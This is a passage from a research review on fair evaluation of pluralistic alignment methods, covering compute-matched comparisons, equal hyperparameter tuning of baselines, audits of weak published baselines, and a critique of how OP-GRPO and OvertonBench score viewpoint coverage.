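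Best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N candidates and keeps one, benefits from both having more candidates and choosing well among them. Mirzaei separated these effects by comparing selection methods on the same eight answers. Counting votes beat asking the model to pick the best answer by 8 to 11 points with the smallest model, but by only 1 to 2 points with the 7B model, too little to distinguish from chance.

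Free-text replies about the streets plan can't be counted this way because no two are identical. A team can instead set a floor by choosing at random from the same candidates, and a ceiling by using an oracle that picks the candidate with the highest score on the test itself. Ma and colleagues ran the oracle test on their personalized candidates and found that the language model had already written some very good ones, but general-purpose reward models recovered only a small part of the possible gain.

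### When training pays for itself

A trained method costs a lot once and little per answer, while a prompt costs nothing to train but makes every query longer. Suppose a team trains on 1,000,000 tokens. By the estimate above, a training token costs three times as much as a token the model only processes, so the training counts as 3,000,000 forward-pass tokens. If the prompted baseline adds 1,500 tokens of instructions and examples to each query, the training pays for itself after

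3,000,000 / 1,500 = 2,000 queries.

Prompt caching lets a provider store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them whenever another query begins with exactly the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the prompt adds the cost of only 150 full-price tokens to each query after the first, and the break-even point rises to about 20,000 queries. Caching helps less if each query retrieves different examples, or if residents return so rarely that the stored results have expired.

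The number of users matters too. The table's figures apply when the cache never expires and the trained model no longer needs the 1,500 tokens.

| Trained method | Text in the prompted baseline | Total queries, no caching | Total queries, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | The same for everyone | 2,000 | About 20,000 |
| One model for everyone | Different for each of 1,000 residents | 2,000 | 11,000 |
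| A model for each of 1,000 residents | Different for each resident | 2,000,000 | About 20,000,000 |

With one shared model and no caching, 1,000 residents need to ask only two questions each to offset the compute used for training. With caching, they need to ask 20 each if they share a prompt, but only 11 if they have personal prompts, because prompting then requires processing every resident's text once without the cache. If each resident has a separate model trained on 1,000,000 tokens, each has to ask 2,000 questions. A resident's own history is usually much smaller. Training on 20,000 tokens would take 40 questions to offset, or about 390 with caching.

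*Latent Personal Memory* (2026) makes this kind of case for its method, which compresses a user's history into a set of learned vectors so that the system processes the history only once. A method that trains on other people's choices but still reads the user's full history with every query never makes up for the compute used in training, so it is worth using only if it gives better answers.

The calculation also assumes models of equal size. If a trained 7-billion-parameter model replaces a prompted one with 70 billion, and the question and answer take 500 tokens, the compute saved matches the compute used for training after about 154 queries. *MELABenchv1* (2025), which compares small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones on Maltese, also finds that prompting becomes less efficient as queries accumulate.

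Compute may cost less than collecting human judgments. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o, so 3 million tokens would cost $7.50. At PRISM's hourly rate, 1,000 human judgments taking a minute each would cost £150. Prompts can also have setup costs, but the most expensive automatic prompt search in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) cost under $10.

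### Why curves say more than one matched point

A comparison at one matched budget may not hold at another. Tran and Kiela gave single models and groups of cooperating models the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 100 tokens, models in a debate answered 37.0% of questions correctly and single models 29.0%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. With 500 tokens, single models scored 39.0% and debate 38.0%. Researchers who tested only 100 tokens would have recommended debate, although the models hardly reason at all with so few.

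The number of samples can also change which method wins. In *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), a model trained for use with four attempts per question does worse than an ordinary model when each gets one attempt, and catches up at about two. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds that best-of-N improves steadily with more samples in only some of its tests, probably because a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model overrates.

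A plot of accuracy against cost shows where such lines cross, and Mirzaei's procedure makes one affordable:

1. Generate 16 answers to each question with the baseline.
2. Draw random subsets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 answers, and record each subset's majority answer and total tokens.
3. Average over 200 draws per size to get the baseline's curve.
4. Measure what the new method really spends per question, and compare it with the curve at that cost.

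On the school problems, the smallest model's score rises from 70.1% at 297 tokens to 80.9% at 4,749, so a method that uses 4,000 tokens needs to score about 80% to be worth using.

For pluralistic methods, the second step has to fit the type of pluralism being tested. A majority vote suits tests of steerable pluralism that have one correct answer. It would remove every minority view from a test of distributional pluralism, so there the team should use the proportions of answers in each subset. For Overton pluralism, the model can merge the answers in each subset into one reply, and the compute this takes counts towards the budget.

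The compute axis should show what each system used, which may differ from what the researchers requested. In Tran and Kiela's study, a single call to Gemini 2.5 produced much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while systems that made several calls produced more, so systems with equal budgets may not have used equal compute. One method in Mirzaei's study retries when the model judges its own answer wrong, but with the smallest model it never retried, so it was equivalent to a single attempt.

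The compute axis should include input tokens too, especially for methods that read long user histories. Mirzaei counts only output tokens in the main figures. Including input tokens increased best-of-N's largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points, because the model has to reread all eight answers before choosing one.

Token counts don't measure response time or memory use. Six helper models running in parallel may answer quickly but occupy several times the memory of one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) measures the time to a complete answer and peak memory use alongside quality. If a method leads when quality is plotted against tokens but trails when it is plotted against waiting time, the paper should include both plots, because waiting time matters more for a city's planning chatbot than for an overnight survey simulation.

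## Tuning baselines as carefully as the new method

A comparison of two methods for a car-free streets chatbot can be unfair even when both use the same residents' data and compute per training run, if the team tried twenty versions of one method and only one version of the other. Every method has hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. DPO's include the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and a number that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Teams usually search through many settings for their own method and keep the best. If they run the baseline once with default settings, part of the reported gain comes from the search.

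### What a search is worth

Suppose a method's validation scores across settings are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected best score then rises with the number of settings tried.

| Trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 63.1 |
| 20 | 63.7 |
| 50 | 64.5 |

If a team entered this same method twice, once after 20 trials and once with a single default trial, the first entry would seem to lead by 3.7 points. Five trials give 2.3 of those points, so a team that can't run 20 trials for its baseline should still run a few.

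The figure of 60 is based on the assumption that the default is no better than a random setting. A good default can score as well as the best of several random trials, but a default suited to a different model or dataset may score well below the mean.

The calculation also works without a bell curve. *Show Your Work* (2019) estimates the expected best of n trials from the scores a team has already recorded:

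expected best of n = Σ v × [F(v)^n − G(v)^n],

where F(v) is the share of recorded trials that scored v or lower, and G(v) is the share that scored lower than v. The bracket is the probability that the best of n random draws is exactly v. If five trials scored 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63, the best of two draws is 63 with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and its expected value is 61.1. A plot of this value against n, with one line per method, shows readers whether the ranking depends on the tuning budget.

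The lines can't extend past the number of trials the team ran, and short searches can make the worse method look better. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) checks for this by running 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, then counting how often samples of 15 to 30 trials would reverse the result. Luck also affects comparisons with equal budgets. In the bell-curve example, the best of 20 trials has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so two identical methods with 20 trials each would differ by more than a point on average.

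### Why a separate test set doesn't close the gap

The best validation score in a search is partly luck, and testing the chosen version on new users removes that part. The rest of the gain comes from better settings and carries over to the test. An untuned baseline lacks this gain, even when the test set is clean.

| Share of the variation in validation scores due to real differences between settings | Validation score, best of 20 | Expected test score | Untuned baseline, test |
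|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7 | 63.7 | 60.0 |
| Half | 63.7 | 61.9 | 60.0 |
| None | 63.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) showed the effect with real models. For each search size, it drew 100,000 samples of trained models and recorded the test score of the model with the best validation score in each. Where validation and test scores were correlated, larger searches gave higher test scores. The paper points out that the number of models trained therefore helps explain a result, but most papers don't report it.

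Pluralistic methods are probably closer to the middle row than the first, because their validation sets are often small. With 200 choices, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, more than the 2-point spread in the example. Scoring every setting on the same choices cancels some of this noise, but a team with so little data would gain more from recruiting more validation users than from running more trials.

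### Audits of published baselines

The best-documented case comes from physics. Partial differential equations describe how fluids and other systems change over time, and many papers claim that neural networks solve them faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that made this claim about equations related to fluids. They judged each comparison by two rules:

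- It has to compare the two solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time. A numerical solver can also run faster if it gives up some accuracy, so leaving it at a high-accuracy setting makes it look slow.
- It has to use a numerical method that is efficient for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule. The true share could be higher, since McGreivy and Hakim counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains.

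They then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the numerical method beat the neural network in seven. In one of these, a claimed 12-fold speedup became a 35- to 500-fold slowdown. The neural network still won in the other three, although in the most cited of them its speedup fell from about 1,000-fold to 7-fold. The ten papers weren't a random sample, so these results don't give a failure rate for the whole field.

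Machine learning on graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other, has a similar problem. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a value another paper had already published for the same method.

That percentage sounds worse than it is. The papers contain about 31 results each, and if each result independently had a 3.5% chance of falling short, two thirds of papers would have at least one that did. Ritzert also compares each result with the best earlier value, which would be high even if every team had tuned equally well, because it is the maximum of many teams' attempts. Some of the values may come from incompatible test procedures, and the analysis doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

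The size of the gaps is better evidence of weak baselines. In 38.5% of cases, replacing a paper's figure with the best published one closed at least half the distance to the record on that dataset. Gaps were less common on a group of datasets with a public leaderboard, perhaps because researchers can easily look up what a baseline should score.

### What happened when researchers re-tuned old methods

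Re-tuning studies fix the weak baselines that audits count, and show how much of the reported gain remains. Recommender systems, which predict what each user will like, are the closest of these fields to personalization. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) carefully set up matrix factorization, a standard technique that describes each user and item with a short list of numbers. The technique then beat the published score of every new method from the previous five years on a widely used benchmark. The papers reporting those scores already included a search for good settings, significance tests and reproducible results, so the usual good practices had not been enough.

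The problem seems to have persisted. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found more recent papers that left baselines untuned or kept their embeddings artificially small.

Optimizers are the algorithms that decide how each training step changes a model, and AdamW has long been the usual choice. Several papers claimed that newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that changing only the learning rate in a commonly copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. After they tuned all eleven optimizers, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the largest speedup fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

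Careful tuning still didn't produce an agreed ranking. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and ranked different optimizers highest. Wen and colleagues think the rankings differ largely because the two studies processed different amounts of text per step and searched different learning rates.

Comparisons of LoRA variants show why using the same setting for every method can be unfair. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested plain LoRA and many proposed improvements on language-understanding tasks. Plain LoRA averaged 55.2 at the lowest learning rate and 79.7 at its best. Only one variant clearly exceeded that peak, with 81.4. Some variants mainly help at low learning rates, so a paper that compared every method at a low rate could have reported a large gain from one that adds almost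 nothing to well-tuned LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods and also found that the plain version often matched or beat the others.

In research on reasoning, the weak baseline was often the same model before training. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the score published by its developer or in standardized tests such as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. They write that much of the apparent improvement could come from a better prompt format, the recommended sampling settings or a program that reads answers more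 reliably.

Established training methods can also be underestimated. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) re-tested supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning against newer methods that blend the two. The older sequence did better, and on mathematics it did so even with 50 reinforcement-learning steps instead of 500.

### Testing a method on a rival's terms

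The choice of datasets and competitors can favour a new method even when every baseline is well tuned. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) measured this with two pairs of methods for analysing genetic data. The first pair sorts cancer patients into subtypes, and the second finds genes that are more active in one group of samples than another. The researchers repeated each method's published evaluation, then tested the method with the datasets, competitors and scoring from the other paper in its pair.

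| Method | In its own paper's test | In the other paper's test |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly the best of four | Among the three worst at finding subtypes that differ in survival |
| NEMO | First or tied for first on two of four measures | Still the best |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Below every competitor in 17 of 24 |
| MBCdeg | Good, except in some settings where it failed | Below every competitor in 10 of 15 |

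The datasets made the most difference. PINSPlus's own paper had already found significant survival differences in nine of the same ten cancer types, using data from the same source, but the method did badly on the other team's versions. This suggests that the results differed because of how each team cleaned and filtered the data.

Four methods are too few to estimate how common this is. Nießl and colleagues also accept that they knew these methods less well than their inventors did and may have chosen worse settings. Some of the methods may suit different problems. Each of these explanations is still a reason not to rely on a test that only the method's inventors designed.

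### Which of these lessons apply to alignment

We can't use the percentages from physics and graph learning to estimate how many pluralistic alignment papers have weak baselines. Numerical analysts have spent decades improving their solvers, so a newcomer can easily miss a good one. But pluralistic alignment has few established methods to overlook, and the weak baselines described in earlier sections mostly came from hastily written or missing prompts.

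Alignment methods are also sensitive to their settings, since they use the same optimizers and often the same fine-tuning techniques. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained DPO models over a dense grid of settings and concluded that teams need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and goal. Validation loss, a standard measure of training progress, was only weakly related to which settings did best on benchmarks. A team that chooses its DPO baseline's settings by validation loss and its own method's settings by the final metric therefore gives its own method an advantage, even if both get the same number of trials.

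*Pre-DPO* (2025) tuned its DPO baseline in two stages. It first tried seven values of the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point, then combined the best two with four learning rates, for a total of 15 DPO runs. Its own method usually needed a higher value of that setting than DPO did, so using the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

In its main comparison, *InCo-DPO* (2025) uses an earlier paper's recommended settings for the baselines but searches four learning rates for the new method. This does little harm if the recommended settings already suit these models. In the bell-curve example, though, the best of four trials beats a typical one by about 2 points, and readers can't tell how much of the reported gain came from the extra tuning.

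The cross-design experiment may be the most relevant to pluralism, because the gain from personalization depends heavily on how often the users in a dataset disagree. A method that performs best on simulated users with opposite tastes should also be tested on a competing paper's dataset.

### A procedure for equal tuning

1. Set the number of trials in advance, and make it the same for every method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a contest that allows 20 trials per search, repeats the whole search five times and scores the median, so that one lucky search can't decide the result. For recommender systems, *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) advises at least 40 trials with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next.
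2. Give each method its own search range. Wen and colleagues found that the best value of one shared setting was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that AdamW's settings can also make a new optimizer look worse than it is. If the best value lies at the end of a range, widen the range.
3. Count prompts as hyperparameters. A new wording, a different set of examples or another sampling temperature is a trial, and so is a change to the program that reads the answers.
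4. Choose the final version of every method on the same validation users, with the same score. This includes the choice of when to stop training. None of these users should appear in the test.
5. Reproduce each baseline's published result on its original data before applying it to new data.
6. Ask the baseline's authors to check the setup.
7. Publish the number of trials, the ranges and the chosen settings for every method. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a re-check of language models for graph data, adds that papers should mark any scores they copied from elsewhere, and copy them only if the data splits, inputs and tuning match.

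Equal numbers of trials don't always mean equal effort. Twenty trials cover one hyperparameter well but six very thinly, so a complicated method may need more. Testing a prompt takes minutes and a training run may take a day, so a team that equalized total compute, as in the previous section, would give the prompt hundreds of trials. The plot of expected best score against the number of trials helps because a method that leads at every number wins under any of these budgets.

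The trial count should also include the trials run while developing the new method. If a team spent months changing its design and checking the results on PRISM, the 20 trials reported in the paper are only the last part of a much longer search. The simplest safeguard is to keep one dataset out of development and use it only for the final comparison. Nießl and colleagues suggest reusing the whole test design from an earlier study by other people.

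Using early results can reduce the compute needed for a search. Mahadik found that DPO models saved partway through training give an early signal about which settings will do well. However, Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse before training ends. It therefore seems reasonable to use early results to discard bad settings within a method, but to compare methods only after full training.

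### Reproduction checks and their limits

If a baseline scores 64% in its own paper and 57% when another team repeats the experiment, something is wrong with the setup, and the team should find the problem before using the baseline in a comparison. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) notes that when a technical problem slightly lowers a competing method's score, researchers tend to accept the result, whereas they would keep looking for the error if the method were their own.

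Reproducing a result takes more than a published description. Nießl and colleagues looked for papers whose public code could regenerate the reported results, and most candidates failed. In one of the four that passed, a default option in the team's software sometimes replaced a competitor's accuracy score with 1 minus the true value. This error had helped the competitors, so correcting it increased the new method's lead. A reproduction check can therefore also strengthen a paper's claim.

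Reproducing a published score shows that the code works as intended, but the score may come from poor tuning. In the film-rating example, a team could have reproduced the published matrix factorization score exactly and still had a weak baseline. The original score is a minimum to reach before tuning starts. It also helps to look for the highest published score for the same method on the same data.

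A method's developers can often spot in minutes a mistake that would take another team days to find. Nießl and colleagues cite one comparison whose co-authors included the developers of every method, and another whose researchers asked developers to check the implementations. A team could send each baseline's developers the code, search ranges and validation results it used, allow a few weeks for a reply, and say in the paper who answered. It should withhold the test scores and keep the same limit on tuning trials, so that the developers' suggestions don't become an extra round of tuning.

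### Official code with default settings

Many researchers run a baseline's official code with its default settings. This protects against programming errors and the charge that they altered the method. But those settings were chosen because they worked for the original model and data. A learning rate chosen for a 7-billion-parameter model and simulated users may be a poor choice for a larger model and real car owners.

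The most informative solution is to report two rows for each method, one with its default settings and one after tuning. The difference shows how much the method depends on its user's skill, which matters to a city whose staff will install the software and never adjust it. Comparing defaults is fair for that purpose, as long as the new method also runs with defaults that were fixed before anyone tried it on the new data. A claim that the new algorithm is better should rest on the tuned results.

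### Neutral comparison studies

A team that has spent a year on its own method will find it hard to work as carefully on competing methods, even if everyone is honest. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) calls this a familiarity advantage and gives the example of two optimizers, Lion and Sophia. Lion's developers reported that it beat AdamW. Sophia's developers later found that Sophia did best and that AdamW was slightly ahead of Lion. The two teams used models of different sizes, so familiarity may not fully explain the conflicting results.

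Boulesteix and Eugster argue for leaving such comparisons to neutral studies, which must meet three conditions: the study's main purpose is the comparison, its authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the methods, datasets and measures rationally. To show the need, they cite twelve years in which hundreds of papers on classifying genetic data each claimed to beat existing methods. They also warn against treating the comparison among baselines in such a paper as neutral, because the baselines may all have received little attention. Dong and colleagues' comparison of eight personalization methods, discussed earlier, meets the first condition.

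Neutral researchers can still accidentally favour a method if they have used it for years and are new to the rest. Their choices of datasets and measures are partly arbitrary, and Boulesteix and Eugster note that most studies include at most 10 to 15 datasets, probably too few given how much rankings vary. Applying every method in the same standard way also leaves out the adjustments a specialist would make for a particular problem. A method that loses in a neutral study may therefore be the right one for some cities.

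Compute is a more practical obstacle. Eight methods with 20 trials each on three datasets need 480 training runs, before any repeats to measure chance variation. Another obstacle is that journals often prefer papers that introduce something new. Automation may eventually reduce the work. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* asked a language model to build simple baselines for published deep-learning tasks in the physical and life sciences. The median baseline recovered 95.5% of the gap between a trivial prediction and the published model. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, so some baselines did much worse. The same approach may not work for conflicting human preferences, but a reviewer could try it on a new paper at little cost.

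## Keeping the metric independent of the proposed method

A well-tuned baseline can still lose unfairly if the metric rewards something that only the new method learned to produce. Suppose a team trains a model to list residents' positions on car-free streets, then scores every method by how many positions it lists. Part of the new model's lead will come from its training to produce what the metric counts. A metric can favour its author's method in at least four ways.

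| Problem | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The test score resembles the training reward | Both count listed positions | A metric that played no part in training |
| The test items come from the training dataset | One language model wrote the positions for both | Positions collected from residents |
| The output format suits the scorer | Only the new model gives each position its own sentence | The same format for every method |
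| The definition of success changes after the method exists | "Residents feel represented" becomes "the reply mentions their position" | Scores under both definitions |

None of these requires bad faith, since a team that cares about coverage will naturally train and test for it. OP-GRPO, an unusually well-documented method from 2026, involves all four to some degree.

### How an entailment model counts viewpoints

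The Modular Pluralism and VITAL tests used a natural language inference (NLI) model to check answers for listed values. An NLI model estimates the probability that one text implies another. For example, "Closing the street would let children walk to school safely" should get a high probability of implying the reference position "Road safety matters". The scorer then averages the probabilities over all reference positions or counts how many exceed a threshold.

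Matching each sentence of an answer against the references takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can give long answers a large advantage, as was already suspected in VITAL. Suppose each sentence has a 3% chance of matching a given reference by accident, independently of the others. An answer with 10 sentences has a 26% chance of at least one accidental match (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and one with 30 sentences has a 60% chance.

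Sentence structure can also affect NLI scores. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) say they gave up on NLI because it broke down on long texts and on sentences that made several claims. They give no figures, but if they are right, an answer with one claim per sentence will outscore a flowing paragraph with the same views.

### Where OP-GRPO's training and main test overlap

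Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, wanted small models to present many perspectives without a special prompt. They started from ValuePrism, the dataset behind the Value Kaleidoscope tests described earlier. A language model generated its lists of values, rights and duties, and human annotators checked them. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and had another language model add perspectives to some of the shorter lists. The resulting dataset, OP-V2, has 30,781 situations with at least five reference perspectives each. Training then works as follows:

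1. Supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 examples teaches the model a fixed format, with a list of one-sentence perspectives followed by a summary paragraph.
2. The model writes several answers to each situation, and a text-similarity model pairs each listed perspective with at most one reference.
3. Each answer earns up to 1.5 points for the share of references it matches, up to 0.3 for avoiding duplicates and up to 0.2 for following the format.
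4. Reinforcement learning uses these points as its reward.

The main test uses other situations from OP-V2. Qwen2.5-3B scored 27.2 with a prompt asking for multiple perspectives and 46.7 after OP-GRPO training. An NLI model scored the responses, while a separate similarity model provided the training reward, so the higher score can't be due only to exploiting the similarity model's mistakes. But the reward and the test both measure coverage of the same kind of reference, much as a max-min method and its test can share an objective.

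The model may have learned to consider more perspectives, but it certainly learned which perspectives ValuePrism tends to list, and the 19.5-point gain doesn't separate the two effects. The model's sample answers have headings such as "Right to privacy" and "Duty to contribute", in the style of the references. Testing on new items from the training source is normal in machine learning, and it would be the right test for someone who wanted lists like ValuePrism's.

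Fu and colleagues repeated the test with two other NLI models and a stricter threshold. The trained 3B model beat its prompted version both times. It also mostly kept its lead over Modular Pluralism, although with one NLI model the lead disappeared for situations with ten references (25.8 against 26.0). They conclude that the gains don't come from evaluation artefacts, but that goes too far because the repeated tests used the same references and answer format.

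The repeat also shows that the absolute scores mean little. For the same ten-reference situations and threshold, the trained 3B model's accuracy was 10.5% with one NLI model and 53.4% with the other.

### A prompt that asked for the wrong thing

The prompted baseline was at a disadvantage because it was prompted to give historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, while the references are values, rights and duties. A good paragraph on the history of traffic in the city centre would score almost nothing. The model was also prompted to combine the perspectives in paragraphs, which probably produced many of the multi-claim sentences that NLI handles badly.

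The Modular Pluralism baseline was prompted to give a different perspective in each sentence, and it scored 39.2, the same as GPT-5.4 with the ordinary prompt. Modular Pluralism also had six community models and a 14-billion-parameter summariser, so its score can't be attributed to the format alone. An easy experiment would be to give the 3B model a prompt such as "Name the values, rights and duties at stake, one per sentence", with a few examples from OP-V2. The model after supervised fine-tuning alone would be an even closer control, because it has learned the format and the dataset's vocabulary but has not been trained with the coverage reward.

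Length doesn't explain the result. The trained 3B model's summaries averaged 327 tokens, not counting the list it writes before the summary, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism and 897 for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model that scored 34.0 with the ordinary prompt. The penalty for duplicates seems to keep the summaries short. When Fu and colleagues removed it, answers kept growing during training, but test coverage was no higher.

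Extra length isn't always padding, though. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that ordinary alignment training makes answers longer partly because one answer combines information that the original model would have spread over several. Comparing answers at equal length removes that benefit along with the padding, so a paper should report scores at both natural and equal lengths.

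### How OvertonBench scores representation

OvertonBench, the benchmark that Poole-Dayan and colleagues built after abandoning NLI, takes its scores from people's own ratings. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions, and for each question did three things:

- wrote a short opinion;
- rated answers from eight language models on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully);
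- voted on at least ten opinions written by other participants.

An algorithm groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found,

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it.

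On gun control, for example, participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which contained about 61% and 5% of participants, so its coverage was 0.33 and its weighted coverage 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the groups. Across all questions, the eight models averaged 0.39 after an adjustment for question difficulty. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17.

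The groups seem to reflect real differences, since people approved of 85% of the opinions from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But only about 60 people answered each question, and some groups are tiny. On a question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for satisfying one of the four groups, but that group was a single person, or 1.7% of the participants. The score weighted by group size, 0.017, is the better guide in that case, so papers should report both scores.

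Evaluating a new model requires new human ratings, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict them. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicts a participant's rating of one answer from that person's opinion and ratings of seven other answers. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated model scores. However, each ranking behind that figure used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. If all eight models are ranked by the predicted scores in the paper's table, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. These figures are rough because they cover only 15 political questions, on which most models scored close together. They support Poole-Dayan and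 colleagues' recommendation to use the automated version to discard weak candidates and to collect human ratings for the finalists.

### Feeling represented and being mentioned

Fu and colleagues tested their models on OvertonBench's questions but changed the judge's instructions, as they explain in an appendix. They think the original prompt favours answers that take the user's side over answers that present several sides. They instead ask the judge whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's opinion, and tell it not to penalise an answer just for including others.

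In an invented example, one reply argues for more car-free streets, and another describes all three positions in a sentence each. The table gives each group's average score from the judge.

| Reply | The judge looks for | Expand | Expand with exemptions | Keep access | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Feeling represented | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1/3 |
| All three positions | Feeling represented | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
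| One-sided | A matching perspective | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| All three positions | A matching perspective | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3/3 |

The one-sided reply wins under the original definition but loses under the new one. So Fu and colleagues have a point, because a balanced reply can narrowly miss the threshold with every group. But the new prompt specifies whether a mention is enough, which the original question left to participants.

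Fu and colleagues also switched the judge to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and showed it only the participant's written opinion, not their ratings. In a 250-rating pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Flash was off by an average of 0.94 points with the opinion alone and 0.64 points with the ratings added. The evidence that the original judge tracks human ratings therefore doesn't apply to the adjusted version.

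| | OP-V2 (NLI) | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained models take the top two places on OP-V2. On the adjusted outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 comes first and the trained 3B model falls to fifth of seven, behind GPT-OSS-20B and Modular Pluralism. The paper's claim that a small trained model can surpass much larger systems holds for this 3B model only on OP-V2, which shares its source with the training data.

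The training seems to help beyond ValuePrism, since all four small models in the paper scored higher on the adjusted benchmark after training, by 0.03 to 0.09. The smaller gains, though, are about the size of the margins of error in the original human study. It is unknown how much a better prompt would have raised the scores.

The paper gives no scores under the original instructions, so readers can't tell whether participants would feel better represented by the trained models. Getting the original judge's predictions would take about 3,600 short queries per model, one for each participant-question pair.

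Fu and colleagues deserve credit for printing the new prompt in full, describing the result as an adjusted setting, and reporting an outside benchmark on which their models don't win, which made this analysis possible. They also had GPT-5.4 rate answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, none of which was part of the reward. The trained 3B model scored 4.54 out of 5, the prompted version 4.14 and Modular Pluralism 4.40, and GPT-4.1 ranked the three in the same order. These ratings are independent evidence of general quality, apart from any biases of the judges, which the next section covers. They provide little evidence of whether people hold the perspectives in the answers.

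### Why coverage needs a check on validity

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a diverse answer can still include viewpoints that nobody in the relevant population supports. Coverage can't detect this because it only measures the share of real viewpoints that appear in the answer. Validity measures the share of viewpoints in the answer that are real. If a city's residents hold three positions, a reply that lists those three and a reply that adds nine invented ones both have perfect coverage, but the first has 100% validity and the second has 25%.

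OP-GRPO's reward has no validity term, so it does not penalize an unsupported perspective that differs from the others on the list. OvertonBench has no explicit penalty either, but it offers some protection because a car owner who finds her view in one line out of thirty may well rate the reply below 4. A long list could then match every reference in an NLI test and still leave every group of residents dissatisfied.

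Yang and colleagues, whose fan-fiction results appeared earlier, measured both coverage and validity when they asked five models for unusual uses of everyday objects. Making the output more random raised coverage of human answers from 21% to 50%, while validity, the share of model answers that resembled any human answer, fell from 97% to 92%. A fresh sample of human answers scored 89% on coverage and 90% on validity, so the human score is a more sensible target for validity than 100%.

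### Checks that a team can run

The team should run at least one metric published by another group, with its original questions, judge, prompt and threshold. The team can also report an adjusted version in the next column.

The baselines should answer in the same format as the new method. If the new method writes one perspective per sentence, the prompted baseline should receive that instruction and a few examples. Another option is to have one model rewrite every method's answers in a common format before scoring, with a check that the rewriting doesn't add or drop views.

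The simplest way to equalize answer length is to give every method the same word limit. Cutting off finished answers is less fair, because it would remove a minority position that appears only in the last paragraph.

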